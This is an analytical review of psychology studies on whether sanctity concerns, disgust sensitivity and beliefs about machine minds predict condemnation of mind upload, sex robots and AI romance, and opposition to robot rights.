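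The control is imperfect because the 12-item science fiction scale measures enthusiasm as well as exposure. Someone who knows about mind upload from films could still disagree with its statement "I think science fiction is an interesting topic". Attitudes to technology could also influence whether people like science fiction, rather than the reverse. People who find mind upload appealing probably enjoy stories about it, and those who find it horrible may avoid them. An experiment that gave some people such stories over several weeks could distinguish these possibilities.

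The pilot's result for rational thinking is similarly ambiguous. People who said they enjoyed reasoning were more accepting of upload, but this association disappeared when the researchers added sanctity to the model. They suggest that low disgust sensitivity, rather than enjoyment of reasoning, might explain approval. But they controlled for sanctity scores, which are not a measure of disgust.

### What condemning the scientist implies for robot rights

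Participants in these studies judged a human scientist's decision to upload his mind to a computer. None of the items on the approval scale covers people's obligations to the uploaded mind. Someone could think he should never have uploaded himself and still think it would be murder to switch him off. One item is the statement that the scientist should be punished for what he did, which makes most sense if he is still a person after the transfer.

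The comparison between the computer and the chimpanzee provides only limited evidence about substratism, the tendency to give a being less moral weight because it is made of non-biological material. Participants judged the transfer, and they could condemn all four transfers equally while caring much more about the chimpanzee than about the computer. If they had been asked how wrong it would be to harm the scientist afterwards, a difference between the versions would have been good evidence of substratism.

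The studies provide better evidence on whether opposition comes from disbelief that machines can feel. The story says that the scientist wakes up inside the computer, and in Study 2 some participants also read how he felt there. This description made no significant difference to their judgments, though it should have softened them if people condemned the upload because they thought nobody would be left to feel anything. However, the researchers did not ask whether participants believed the story. Some may have thought that the scientist had died and that a program was now imitating him, and people who value sanctity may be more likely to think so.

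An uploaded human has a better claim to rights than most robots, since he has a past and perhaps a family, and he held legal rights before the transfer. Some people who believe in souls may think that he took his soul with him, and they might want to protect him even though they condemn uploading. Others may think that he left it behind. Sanctity concerns could therefore increase support for an upload's rights in some people and reduce it in others.

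A small change to the experiment would make it a more direct test of attitudes to robot rights. After reading about the upload, participants could say whether a technician may delete the uploaded scientist, and a second group could answer the same question about a program with identical abilities that was never human. If people high in sanctity condemned the upload but were no more willing than others to allow either deletion, sanctity would predict opposition to changing humans but not to protecting machines.

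## Sanctity and disgust as predictors of condemning intimacy with machines

People high in sexual disgust tend to condemn mind upload, even though the story they are judging involves no sex. They will almost certainly condemn sex robots too, but they also tend to disapprove of casual sex between humans, so researchers could learn little about their attitude to machines from that alone. To find out whether people object to the machine or to the sex, researchers have to compare reactions to a robot and a human in the same situation.

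### A brothel with human or robot workers

Koverola and colleagues made this comparison in two experiments at Helsinki libraries, a pilot with 172 people and a main study with 260. Each participant read one version of a story set in 2035. In the version printed in the paper, Anna, a married civil servant, feels lonely in the evenings on a work trip. She explores a red-light district where sex work is legal and regulated, and finds a brothel that advertises robots nobody can tell from real humans. After checking that the place is hygienic, she pays cash for an hour with a robot. Other versions replaced the robots with humans or made the client single, and the main study also varied the client's gender. No version described sex.

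Participants then completed three scales, each scored from 1 to 7. The first measured condemnation of the client's actions, including how angry, sad or afraid they made the participant feel. The second measured views on buying and selling the service, with statements such as "Paying for the service should be illegal". The third measured judgments of the client's character, such as whether Anna was selfish or immature. The table gives average condemnation in the main study, with men and women weighted equally.

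| Client and worker | Client's actions | Purchase | Client's character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married client, human worker | 3.93 | 4.38 | 4.50 |
| Married client, robot worker | 3.11 | 3.37 | 3.67 |
| Single client, human worker | 2.67 | 3.54 | 3.31 |
| Single client, robot worker | 2.46 | 3.24 | 3.20 |

Participants condemned clients of robots less than clients of humans, as they had in the pilot. The difference was between 0.8 and 1 point for married clients, but only between 0.1 and 0.3 points for single clients. Koverola and colleagues conclude that people condemn clients of robots much less, but this is mainly true of married clients.

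If participants had mainly been worried about the worker, they should have judged single clients much less harshly when the worker was a robot without feelings, which a client cannot exploit, than when the worker was human. The difference was small, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference for the client's actions could be as large as about 0.8 points. The legal, regulated brothel in the story may also have eased worries about exploitation.

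Infidelity seems to have mattered more. When the worker was a robot, participants condemned a married client's actions 0.63 points more than a single client's. Many of them apparently considered sex with a robot a kind of cheating, though less serious than sex with a human. Koverola and colleagues conclude that people see it as closer to sex with another human than to masturbation, but no version of the story involved masturbation, so they could not test this directly. *The Attitudes of Therapists and Physicians on the Use of Sex Robots* describes Scheutz and Arnold's 2016 survey of 100 American internet users, who thought sex with a robot was more like masturbating or using a vibrator than like sex with a human. The results may differ because visiting a brothel seems more like sex than using a robot at home does.

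### What sanctity and sexual disgust predicted

In the main study, participants with higher sanctity scores condemned the client more on all three scales, and so did those with higher sexual disgust. The table shows how many extra points of condemnation went with each extra point on the predictor.

| Outcome | Sanctity (95% interval) | Sexual disgust (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Client's actions | 0.51 (0.33 to 0.69) | 0.53 (0.40 to 0.66) |
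| Purchase | 0.47 (0.29 to 0.65) | 0.54 (0.42 to 0.67) |
| Client's character | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.47) | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.38) |

No other moral foundation predicted condemnation in this study. Koverola and colleagues put the foundations and the kinds of disgust in separate models, so it is unclear whether sanctity predicts condemnation among people with the same level of sexual disgust. The two measures overlap because both partly reflect attitudes to sex.

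Sanctity and disgust also overlap with disapproval of brothels in general. Participants also completed a questionnaire on their openness to casual sex, which asks about their recent partners and whether they would want sex before a serious relationship. Those who were more open to it condemned the client less, whether the worker was a human or a robot. Adding this questionnaire to the sanctity model would show whether sanctity predicts condemnation beyond a general dislike of casual sex, but the published models do not include both.

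The pilot gave some evidence that sanctity matters more for robots. For condemnation of the purchase, the slope for sanctity was 0.64 with robot workers, and the interaction coefficient of 0.30 implies a slope of about 0.34 with human workers. The difference was not quite significant (p = .07), appeared on only one of the three scales and did not recur in the main study. But judging by the pilot's precision, the main study's sample of 260 had only about a 60% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Overall, the evidence leans against a stronger role for sanctity with robots but does not rule it out.

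Care also predicted condemnation of the client's actions in the pilot, with a larger coefficient (0.43) than sanctity (0.25). This association did not appear to depend on the worker, so people may have been worried about the client or the client's spouse. In the main study, care did not predict condemnation.

Pathogen disgust mattered only when a married client paid a human. Koverola and colleagues suggest that this is because people associate sex work with infections and robots with cleanliness, but they admit that this does not explain why there was no effect for single clients. Marriage may matter because the client could infect a spouse who never agreed to the risk. The result may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested three kinds of disgust against three outcomes. Either way, the study gives no reason to think that a fear of germs makes people condemn sex with robots.

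### The machine or the sex

According to the story, the robots lack "any kind of consciousness or self-awareness". Participants who accepted this cannot have condemned Anna for making a robot suffer. Not believing that machines can feel would explain why someone had no concern for the robot, but it is no reason to blame Anna.

The boundary view offers a reason to object to sex with robots, since sex is about as intimate as human contact with a machine can be, and these robots were indistinguishable from people. But participants in the main study did not condemn sex with robots more than sex with humans, and sanctity did not predict condemnation more strongly when the worker was a robot. The first result is weaker evidence, because a human worker raises extra objections, such as disease and more serious infidelity, which could outweigh any distaste for the machine. The second is harder to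 explain away, and it suggests that people high in sanctity were objecting to the sexual conduct itself.

Studies that don't involve machines support this interpretation. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, sanctity and disgust sensitivity predicted negative attitudes toward gay people. In *Moral Judgment Toward Individuals in Consensually Non-Monogamous Relationships* (Selterman, Bowen and Datwani, 2025), participants read a story in which someone kills the main character. They judged the victim more morally culpable, and lower in purity and loyalty, if the victim was non-monogamous. People evidently find some sexual conduct impure even when everyone involved is human and consenting.

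Still, a brothel may be a poor setting for testing objections to machines, because people high in sanctity may disapprove of paid sex so much that a robot adds little to their disapproval. Comparing a humanlike robot with a vibrator, each used at home by a single person, would be more useful. Both are machines, but only the robot blurs the line between human and machine.

The samples may also have contained few strong opponents of sex robots. The participants were volunteers from among library visitors in one of the world's more liberal countries, and those in the main study were mostly young and well educated. On average, they rated their agreement that the client's action was disgusting at only 3.23 out of 7. Koverola and colleagues wonder whether people who campaign against sex robots are especially sensitive to purity, but testing this would require a different sample. The researchers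 had no formal hypotheses, so all of their results for sanctity and disgust are exploratory.

### Discomfort with AI romance

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don’t Have to Accept Them*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that 74% of young Americans are uncomfortable with AI romance or find it unethical. People who object only to paid sex have no reason to mind such romance, because it involves no brothel and often no sex.

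The essay openly advocates for marriage, accuses "predatory Big Tech companies" of exploiting lonely people and urges Americans to refuse AI lovers. It also describes the 74% figure too broadly. In the research brief behind the essay, the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, that figure refers to Gen Z adults without a partner, and the figure for Millennials without a partner is 67%. Both figures combine moral objections with mere discomfort, so they cannot show how many people think AI romance is wrong.

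Among young adults without partners, 76% of those with a college education disapproved of AI romance, compared with 67% of those without. More than 80% of those earning at least $100,000 were opposed or uncomfortable, compared with 64% of those earning less than $40,000. But poorer respondents were more likely to see AI as a destructive force, so general hostility to AI cannot explain who rejects AI romance.

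Sexual attitudes may explain some of the condemnation. The Institute for Family Studies' *Young Adults from Intact Families Are Less Comfortable with AI Relationships* predicts that daily pornography users will disapprove less of erotic and relational AI. This resembles the Helsinki finding that people who were more open to casual sex condemned the client less. Attitudes also differed by family background, with 75% of single young adults from intact families opposed to AI romance or uncomfortable with it, compared with 66% of others.

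No published study appears to have tested whether sanctity concerns or disgust sensitivity predicts attitudes to AI romance, although *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) includes romance and sex with AI among the 100 uses it covers. Researchers could test this cheaply by adding sanctity and disgust scales to a survey like the institute's.

### Objections about exploitation, loneliness and infidelity

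People can object to AI romance for reasons unrelated to purity. Most of these reasons involve someone getting hurt, so they should carry less weight when nobody is hurt. The table separates these reasons from impurity.

| Objection | Who gets hurt | A case that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Users whose loneliness a company turns into profit | A free companion that runs privately on the user's own computer |
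| Dependency and loneliness | Users who cannot stop, or who withdraw from other people | An occasional user with close friends |
| Infidelity | The user's human partner | A single user, or a partner who agrees |
| One-sidedness | Users who give love and get none back | An AI that can love, if one ever exists |
| Impurity | Nobody in particular | None of these |

Academic discussion concentrates on harm. *Artificial Intimacy* (Shank, Koike and Loughnan, 2025) discusses AIs as invasive suitors, malicious advisers and tools of exploitation. The public has similar worries. *The Moral Threshold of AI Companionship and Desired Governance* (McStay and Bakir, 2025) found in a representative survey of 2,073 UK adults that people thought AI companions could reduce loneliness but worried about emotional dependency.

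Some evidence supports the concern. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in relationships with AI companions. Participants said the relationships improved their wellbeing and taught them social skills. But they also compared them to a drug they could not quit, and the relationships left them less interested in dating people. Someone who objects to AI romance on these grounds may be weighing real drawbacks, though a sample of 16 is too small to show how common they are.

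Infidelity is a common objection, even though no other person is involved. Cyprus Mail's *When the other person isn't real* (2026) reports a survey of 1,709 American adults commissioned by a website that reviews AI girlfriend apps. Half of them (50.5%) would consider a partner's romance with an AI to be cheating, and another 21.2% would not call it cheating but would be uncomfortable. Only 28.3% said that nothing had happened because an AI is not a real person. Most people therefore did not dismiss the romance on the grounds that the AI has no mind, and they may have been thinking about their partner's feelings rather than the machine's.

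Current users of these apps were more likely than people who had never used one to say that a partner's AI romance could count as cheating (80.6% compared with 44.0%). This fits poorly with the idea that people object to intimacy with machines because it is unfamiliar. However, someone can enjoy an AI romance and still not want their partner to have one, so the users may not have been condemning AI romance in general.

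Users also hide these relationships. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* (2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 and found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to an AI romantic companion. Of these users, 69% said it was important that their partner never learn the full extent of these conversations. They may have expected jealousy or felt embarrassed. Use was also associated with less stable relationships, but the researchers acknowledge that unhappy couples may be more likely to turn to AI.

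Jealousy could also be mistaken for disgust. In *Friends, Lovers or Nothing*, women who had read about a sex robot reported particularly high jealousy and dislike, while men's feelings differed little by type of robot. Women also score higher than men on sexual disgust, so researchers who measure disgust but not jealousy could attribute dislike to disgust when it comes from fear of a rival.

The objection that intimacy with a machine is one-sided is about the machine's mind. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that AI systems can mimic romantic attachment but cannot truly return it, which may limit how fulfilling such relationships are. Doubts about what chatbots can do are a less likely reason for resistance. In *Why Most Resist AI Companions*, De Freitas (2025) found that people consider AI companions more capable than human ones in the respects that companies advertise.

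### Looking for impurity

Impurity was not among the five themes that Shekhar and Mabaso (2026) identified in *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments on an Australian news report about people who love AI companions. They collected 8,757 comments and closely studied 527 of the most popular. The themes covered disappointing human relationships, whether AI intimacy is real, the social causes of loneliness, the effects of constant validation, and companies profiting from private disclosures. If impurity were a common objection, it should turn up when people argue about AI romance unprompted.

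Shekhar and Mabaso's analysis of comments is weak evidence that people don't have purity concerns about intimacy with machines. They interpreted the comments using theories about recognition and surveillance, so they may not have been looking for purity, and they warn that the comments do not represent public opinion. They also mention users being mocked as "delusional or creepy", but "creepy" could just as easily express fear or a dislike of odd behaviour as disgust. People may also give practical reasons for an objection that began as a moral feeling. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most opponents of AI companionship disregarded its potential risks and benefits, but a moral objection need not be about purity.

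Ideas about the sacred can even lead people to view a machine favourably. Four of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a quarter of the total, suggested that their AI companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. Their attitude is closer to the Lele's reverence for the pangolin than to disgust at something out of place.

### Care and authority in relationships with AI

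Research on attitudes to AI romance is more relevant to robot rights when it covers how the partners should treat each other. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) asked 432 American adults to imagine the world in ten years. Participants considered seven relationships, including teacher and student, close friends and long-term romantic partners. Depending on the condition, these were either between two humans or between a human and a superintelligent AI.

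Participants' judgments of humans and AIs differed most for romantic behaviour between long-term partners, which they considered less appropriate when one partner was an AI. But they rejected romance between teachers and students to a similar degree whether or not one of them was an AI. In that case, they seem to have been influenced more by the rule against such relationships than by the involvement of an AI.

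Reinecke and colleagues suggest that people may see romance with an AI as "unnatural or inauthentic". Someone may call the romance inauthentic because they think the AI feels no love, but they could still object to it as unnatural even if the AI did. The survey also asked how real relationships with AI are and whether AI is sentient. Relating those answers to the judgments about romance would help separate the two objections, but the preliminary findings do not include that analysis.

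Participants also resisted applying norms of care, which involve looking after someone without expecting anything in return. The findings do not separate care a human owes an AI from care an AI owes a human, and only the first amounts to moral consideration for the AI. The results for authority are clearer. In nearly every relationship, participants wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI, even when the human was a student and the AI was the teacher. A person who insists on human authority has a reason to oppose a robot's right to refuse orders, whether or not robots disgust her.

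## What predicts refusing moral consideration to machines

Someone who condemns a man for uploading his mind or paying for sex with a robot is judging a human, but the survey closest to the question of robot rights, *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, asked about the machines themselves. Pauketat and Anthis (2022) recruited 300 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. The participants' average age was 34, 60% were women, and most leaned liberal. They read a definition of "robots/AI" that covered robots, computer programs and virtual copies of human brains, so an uploaded mind counted as an AI.

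Three of the survey's outcomes bear on robot rights. Moral exclusion is the refusal to apply ordinary moral standards to a being. The researchers measured it by reverse-scoring agreement with three statements, such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". On average, respondents leaned toward exclusion, scoring 5.00 out of 7. Rights activism, such as willingness to join an online campaign against discrimination toward robots, averaged 2.67 out of 7. Support for six policies, including a ban on cruel punishment of fully autonomous AI, averaged 2.50 out of 5.

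People who scored high on moral exclusion tended to score low on activism (r = −.80) and policy support (r = −.81), so whatever predicts moral exclusion will probably also predict opposition to robot rights. The activism scale is the least trustworthy of the three. It originally included items about protecting people from robots, but Pauketat and Anthis dropped them because participants who said they would campaign for robots tended to say they would campaign against them too. They suspect the wording confused people. Another possible explanation is that some participants are more willing to campaign in general.

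### A regression in six steps

Pauketat and Anthis used hierarchical regression, which means they added predictors in groups, in an order fixed in advance. Unlike De Graaf and colleagues' stepwise method, this keeps every predictor in the model. The table shows the six steps for moral exclusion.

| Step | Predictors added | Variance explained so far | Strongest new predictor (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
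| 1 | Demographics, including politics and religion | 13% | Contact with AI (−0.19) |
| 2 | Concern for the future, abstract thinking | 13% | None |
| 3 | Preference for social hierarchy, science fiction fan identity | 24% | Science fiction fan identity (−0.36) |
| 4 | Broad outlooks, such as global citizenship and techno-animism | 45% | Techno-animism (−0.38) |
| 5 | Attitudes to technology, such as substratism and feeling threatened | 64% | Substratism (0.48) |
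| 6 | Emotions toward AI | 70% | Positive emotions (−0.29) |

Each β comes from the step at which its predictor entered the model, so it is adjusted for earlier predictors but not later ones. Science fiction fans were less inclined to exclude machines (β = −0.36), but this coefficient might shrink if the model also included techno-animism. Positive emotions, such as respect and compassion for AI, entered last, so their coefficient of −0.29 is adjusted for all the other predictors. That makes it a stronger result than a direct comparison with the other coefficients suggests.

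Several rival explanations for a link with sanctity had little support here. Religious and non-religious people were almost equally likely to exclude machines (β = −0.03 for being non-religious). Conservatives excluded machines somewhat more (0.17), but the association narrowly lost significance after correction for the number of tests. Feeling that robots threaten human identity did not predict exclusion (0.01), even though people in the experiments expected androids to damage that identity. However, the identity-threat scale had an alpha of only .50, so it could easily have missed a real association.

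### Disgust at AI is not disgust sensitivity

Participants also rated how much disgust, contempt, anger, horror, fear and anxiety they felt toward robots and AI. Pauketat and Anthis averaged the six ratings into an index of negative emotion, which did not significantly add to the prediction of moral exclusion (β = −0.05). Each extra point on the index was associated with 0.07 points less exclusion, with a 95% interval from 0.19 less to 0.06 more.

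This result seems to count against the boundary view, according to which people who recoil from machines will refuse them moral consideration. But the survey measured only disgust at AI, not disgust sensitivity or sanctity concerns.

Even as a test of disgust felt at AI, the result has two weaknesses. The first is that the index averages disgust with five other emotions, but averaging alone probably did not hide a sizeable effect. An alpha of .86 for six ratings implies an average correlation of about .5 between them, so the index would still track disgust fairly closely. If disgust predicted exclusion at 0.20 and the other emotions had no influence of their own, the index should predict it at about 0.15. The effect would disappear only if another emotion predicted less exclusion. Fear might, because people who are afraid of AI may attribute more of a mind to it.

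The order of the steps is a bigger problem. Emotions entered the regression last, after substratism. If disgust at machines leads people to conclude that machines always count for less than humans, the regression attributes the association to substratism, and disgust explains no additional variance. Positive emotions entered at the same step and probably overlap with disgust, since people who feel disgusted by AI are unlikely to admire it.

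People who refuse machines moral consideration seem to lack warmth toward them more than they loathe them. Pauketat and Anthis sorted participants into three clusters by their emotions and their moral consideration of AI. They describe the emotions of the 110 people in the cluster that gave AI the least moral consideration as distinguished by low positive feeling. People can be indifferent in this way without wanting to defend a boundary between humans and machines.

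### What substratism and techno-animism measure

Substratism, the bias against non-biological beings, was the strongest predictor of moral exclusion (β = 0.48). One of its six items is "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", and someone who agrees with that is close to denying that fairness applies to artificial beings. The two statements are not quite equivalent, since you can put your own children first and still owe strangers fair treatment, but they are similar enough that the association mostly reflects overlap between the questions.

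The item also doesn't measure why people agree with it. It doesn't mention what the beings are made of, so a person could agree because she thinks artificial beings feel nothing, believes from scripture that humans come first, or finds machines repulsive. In a purer measure of substratism, people would read about two beings with the same feelings and abilities, one biological and one not, and judge whether harming one is worse.

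Techno-animism is more interesting for the boundary view. It is the belief that technology, like other non-human things in animism, has a soul, a life force or some degree of personhood. Pauketat and Anthis measured it with three items, after dropping a fourth about humans containing a spirit because it did not fit with the others. One of the three, "The boundaries between humanity, nature, and technology are vague and interchangeable", is close to a denial of the boundary view's first step, that people divide the world into separate kinds. People who scored higher on the scale excluded machines less, as the boundary view would predict.

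However, someone can agree that a boundary is vague without being comfortable with it. Leon Kass complained about such blurring, and he might have agreed with the item while deploring what it describes. The scale as a whole probably does capture some comfort with blurred categories, since few people who dread the blurring would also like the idea of life in machines. But the mind-belief view could also explain the result, because a person who thinks technology has something like a soul has an obvious reason to think that it can be wronged. Techno-animism also predicted how much mind people expected future AI to have (β = 0.28), and the regression for moral exclusion did not control for those expectations, so it cannot show whether blurred categories matter apart from beliefs about minds.

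### How much belief in machine minds explains

The more mind people expected future AI to have, the less they excluded machines from moral consideration. The correlation was −.58, so the two measures share about a third of their variance (0.58² ≈ 0.34). For AI that existed in 2021, when the survey took place, the correlation between perceived mind and exclusion was −.41, and the shared variance was about 17%.

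These figures only roughly show how much belief in AI feelings matters, because half of the six mind items concern thinking, such as the ability to think analytically. When Pauketat and Anthis grouped answers that rose and fell together, expectations about future AI's emotions formed a separate group from expectations about its thinking. Belief in feelings alone might correlate with moral exclusion more strongly or more weakly than the combined score does.

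Some of the other two-thirds of the variance is measurement error. Correcting for the imperfect reliability of the two scales (alphas of .86 and .91) strengthens the correlation to about −.66 and raises the shared variance to 43%. Disgust, sanctity, a sense of threat, worries about who pays when a robot does damage, and simple misunderstanding could each explain part of the remaining 57%. Banks cites research suggesting that Americans who oppose rights for robots may be misinformed about what legal personhood means.

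None of this remainder is evidence for disgust, because subtracting one explanation does not confirm another. Disgust sensitivity correlated at .25 with the Chinese students' attitudes toward gay people, and a trait that correlated that strongly with moral exclusion would account for only about 6% of the variance. The shared third can't be attributed entirely to the mind-belief view either, since some of the disbelief in machine minds may be rationalization.

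Survey participants also rated whether future AIs' feelings will be worth as much as human feelings, and their answers correlated at −.77 with moral exclusion (59% shared variance). Like substratism, this item partly restates the outcome, because it measures how much participants think AIs' feelings matter as well as whether they think those feelings will exist.

A general tendency to withhold moral concern explains much less, so refusing moral consideration to machines seems to be mainly an attitude to machines in particular. Participants placed 12 entities, from a family member to an apple tree, inside or outside their circle of moral concern. People with wider circles were only slightly less inclined to refuse machines moral consideration (r = −.26), even though robots and AI were two of the 12 entities.

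### Moral foundations and robot abuse

In their 2026 study of robot abuse, Yang and colleagues measured participants' concern for sanctity and asked whether society should have laws to protect robots. Each of the 201 participants watched one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot. In the other two, people laughed at a two-legged or a humanoid robot while kicking and pushing it. Participants then completed a 20-item version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, rated their anger and willingness to be around the robot, and answered six open-ended questions.

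Yang and colleagues averaged the three binding foundations (sanctity, loyalty and authority), so their analysis does not separate sanctity from the other two. They subtracted this average from the average for care and fairness, called the difference "progressivism", and split participants at the median (1.63) into a high and a low group. The invented scores below show what information this loses.

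| Person | Care and fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Progressivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A and B have opposite views on purity but the same progressivism score. C cares little about any of the binding foundations and gets that score too, because he also cares less about harm. So a difference between the high and low groups could come from any of the five foundations. Splitting people into two groups also discards information, which typically shrinks a correlation by about a fifth.

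The groups differed reliably on only one of the four numerical outcomes. People high in progressivism were more willing to be physically near the robot, for example by standing next to it (5.97 compared with 5.46 out of 7). Disgust should reduce this willingness because it makes people avoid contact, but fear of being hit by a machine would also reduce it, and the study provides no way to distinguish the two.

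The type of robot mattered more. Participants were over a point angrier when they watched the two-legged or humanoid robot than the spider, and they were more willing to accept the more humanlike machines as companions. This agrees with the conjoint experiment and counts against a simple boundary view. However, the videos differ in more than the robot's shape, since only the spider lost its legs and nobody was laughing at it. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, reanalysed 1,395 stories about people treating robots well or badly and concluded that people saw robots as moral patients to a similar degree whatever their shape.

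In the abuse study's written answers, about 40% of low-progressivism participants who saw one of the more humanlike robots supported some form of legal protection, and 60% opposed it. Most participants who watched the spider rejected protection, regardless of their progressivism. The published reasons for opposing protection are that robots are not alive, feel no pain and are already covered by property law. One person compared a robot to "a house, a guitar, a TV". None of the quoted opponents calls protection unnatural, degrading or disgusting.

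The answer "It feels no pain" clearly supports the mind-belief view. "It is not alive" is more ambiguous, because it could mean that a robot has no feelings or describe what kind of thing a robot is. A follow-up question about an insect or a tree, which are alive but may feel little or nothing, would have helped separate the two. One high-progressivism participant did appeal to something like sanctity, but in the robot's favour, writing that acting like a bully toward a robot is disrespectful to "your own character/soul". A person who thinks cruelty degrades whoever commits it has a purity-based reason to protect even machines that feel nothing.

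### Religion, human superiority and animism in two countries

*Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger survey, of 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan, on values that might lie behind sanctity scores. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots and rated how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot in 13 situations. In one, a child throws rocks at a robot working on a ranch. In another, someone tells a robot it is too ugly to stand at an entrance.

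The researchers adapted these situations from a set about the care foundation. The survey measured belief in the supernatural (including God and spirits), visits to religious places, anthropocentrism (the belief that humans are superior to everything else), and animism, which the researchers combined with a tendency to see human qualities in objects and nature. It had no sanctity or disgust scale. The table shows how strongly three of the measures predicted disapproval of mistreating robots. Negative numbers mean people with higher scores were more accepting of mistreatment.

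| Predictor | United States (β) | Japan (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Supernatural belief | −.07 | .08 |
| Anthropocentrism | −.22 | about −.05 |
| Animism | −.06 | .19 |

The Japanese figure for anthropocentrism is approximate because the association is described as negative in the article but printed as .06. The regression for both countries together implies about −.05. Visits to religious places made no reliable difference in either country.

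Anthropocentrism was the best of these predictors among Americans. Its items include "Humans are superior to all other animals in all important respects", which is about rank rather than contamination. The result fits the threat explanation, under which people who care more about human uniqueness should be more opposed to robot rights. It also fits the mind-belief view, since someone who thinks humans are superior in every important respect probably thinks they are superior at feeling. Empathic concern, a general tendency to feel for others, was a stronger predictor (.29) than anthropocentrism in the combined analysis.

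The small coefficient for supernatural belief makes it less likely that religion would create a misleading link between sanctity concerns and opposition to robot rights. If sanctity concerns and supernatural belief correlated at .5 among Americans, an association of −.07 between belief and disapproval of mistreating robots would produce a correlation of only about −.035 between sanctity concerns and that disapproval, too small to matter in most surveys. If a future American study finds a substantial link between sanctity concerns and opposition to robot rights, religion is unlikely to fully explain it, unless religion affects views on rights much more than views on cruelty.

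Findings on animism appear to conflict. Pauketat and Anthis's American participants excluded machines less if they were high in techno-animism, while Ikari and colleagues' American participants were slightly more accepting of mistreating robots if they were high in animism. Ikari and colleagues suggest that in a culture that separates humans sharply from machines, people who see robots as close to humans may reject them, as in the uncanny valley. This explanation fits the boundary view, but they proposed it after seeing the result and say that it needs further study. The scales also differ. The animism items cover beliefs that a handmade object acquires part of its maker's soul and that the ocean has consciousness, and someone can hold both beliefs and still think of a factory-built robot as a soulless product. The association was also only −.06, which can be statistically significant with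 1,802 people but is too weak to support a theory.

### The missing direct test

No known published study tests whether sanctity concerns or disgust sensitivity predict support for robot rights. In the closest work, MacDorman and Entezari measured a disgust-related trait, but their outcome was how eerie androids seemed. Grundke et al. examined whether monotheistic religiosity changes people's aversion to robots with humanlike minds, which involves neither sanctity scores nor rights. Research that Banks cites links support for robot rights to existing attitudes toward machines, but does not show where those attitudes come from.

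Existing data could partly fill the gap. Yang and colleagues' participants answered sanctity items and said whether the law should protect robots. A direct test would code their answers about the law as for or against protection and relate them to sanctity alone. However, the sample of 201 is small, with an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .20, and the videos of abuse may have made participants more sympathetic than usual. Pauketat and Anthis's data are public, so anyone could check whether the single rating of disgust at AI predicts moral exclusion or policy support in a model without substratism.

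A new survey would also need a good measure of support for robot rights. Banks and Bowman (2023) developed one possible measure over three studies in *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots*. Its 18 items, reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024), are grouped by moral foundation. One of the fairness items is "This robot should have advocates for equal rights", but other items are less directly about rights. One care item is that the robot should be helped to achieve its goals, which a warehouse manager could agree with purely to get deliveries made. Researchers interested in rights would do better to analyse the fairness items separately than to rely on the total score.

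The survey would need about 780 people to detect a correlation of .10 with 80% power, nearly three times as many as Pauketat and Anthis analysed. It would need more to separate sanctity concerns from disgust sensitivity and beliefs about whether machines can feel. Ikari and colleagues' American sample was large enough to detect a correlation of .10, but their questionnaire did not include the six sanctity items.

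## Whether opposition persists when feeling or benefit is granted

If people oppose robot rights because they think robots feel nothing, much of their opposition should disappear when they suppose that robots do feel. Some research suggests it would at least weaken. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites work in which emphasizing an AI's capacity for experience made people more concerned about its welfare and rights. Emphasizing its likeness to humans also increased their concern, which is some evidence against the boundary view.

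### What Americans think sentient AIs deserve

Surveys can grant feeling by asking about sentient AIs. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, did this in late 2021 with 1,232 American adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. While 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, only 48% agreed that they "deserve to be included in the moral circle". In the 2023 data, according to the Sentience Institute, 71% agreed about respect and 38% favoured legal rights. The agreement figures exclude people who answered "No opinion". The drop in support for respect was not statistically significant (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*).

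In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) contrast the 71% with a 2023 finding that 85% think AIs should remain subservient to humans. As they report it, the subservience statement covers AIs in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of the assistant on their phone. The two opinions are also compatible, just as people expect guide dogs to obey and still want the law to protect them from cruelty. In the 2021 data, people who found AI more threatening were more likely to endorse subservience, so many who endorse it may simply want to keep control of AI.

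The survey can't show how much granting sentience reduces opposition, because no comparison group judged the same statements about AIs that feel nothing. The answers about other nonhumans are more informative. Respondents were much more likely to say that animals and the environment deserve to be in the moral circle than to say the same of sentient AIs. Something other than feeling must influence these answers, since sentient AIs can feel by definition, while rivers and forests can't. Naturalness is an obvious possibility, but people also depend on the environment, and animals already exist. Some respondents may find it hard to care about a hypothetical being, or may not really accept that a machine could be sentient.

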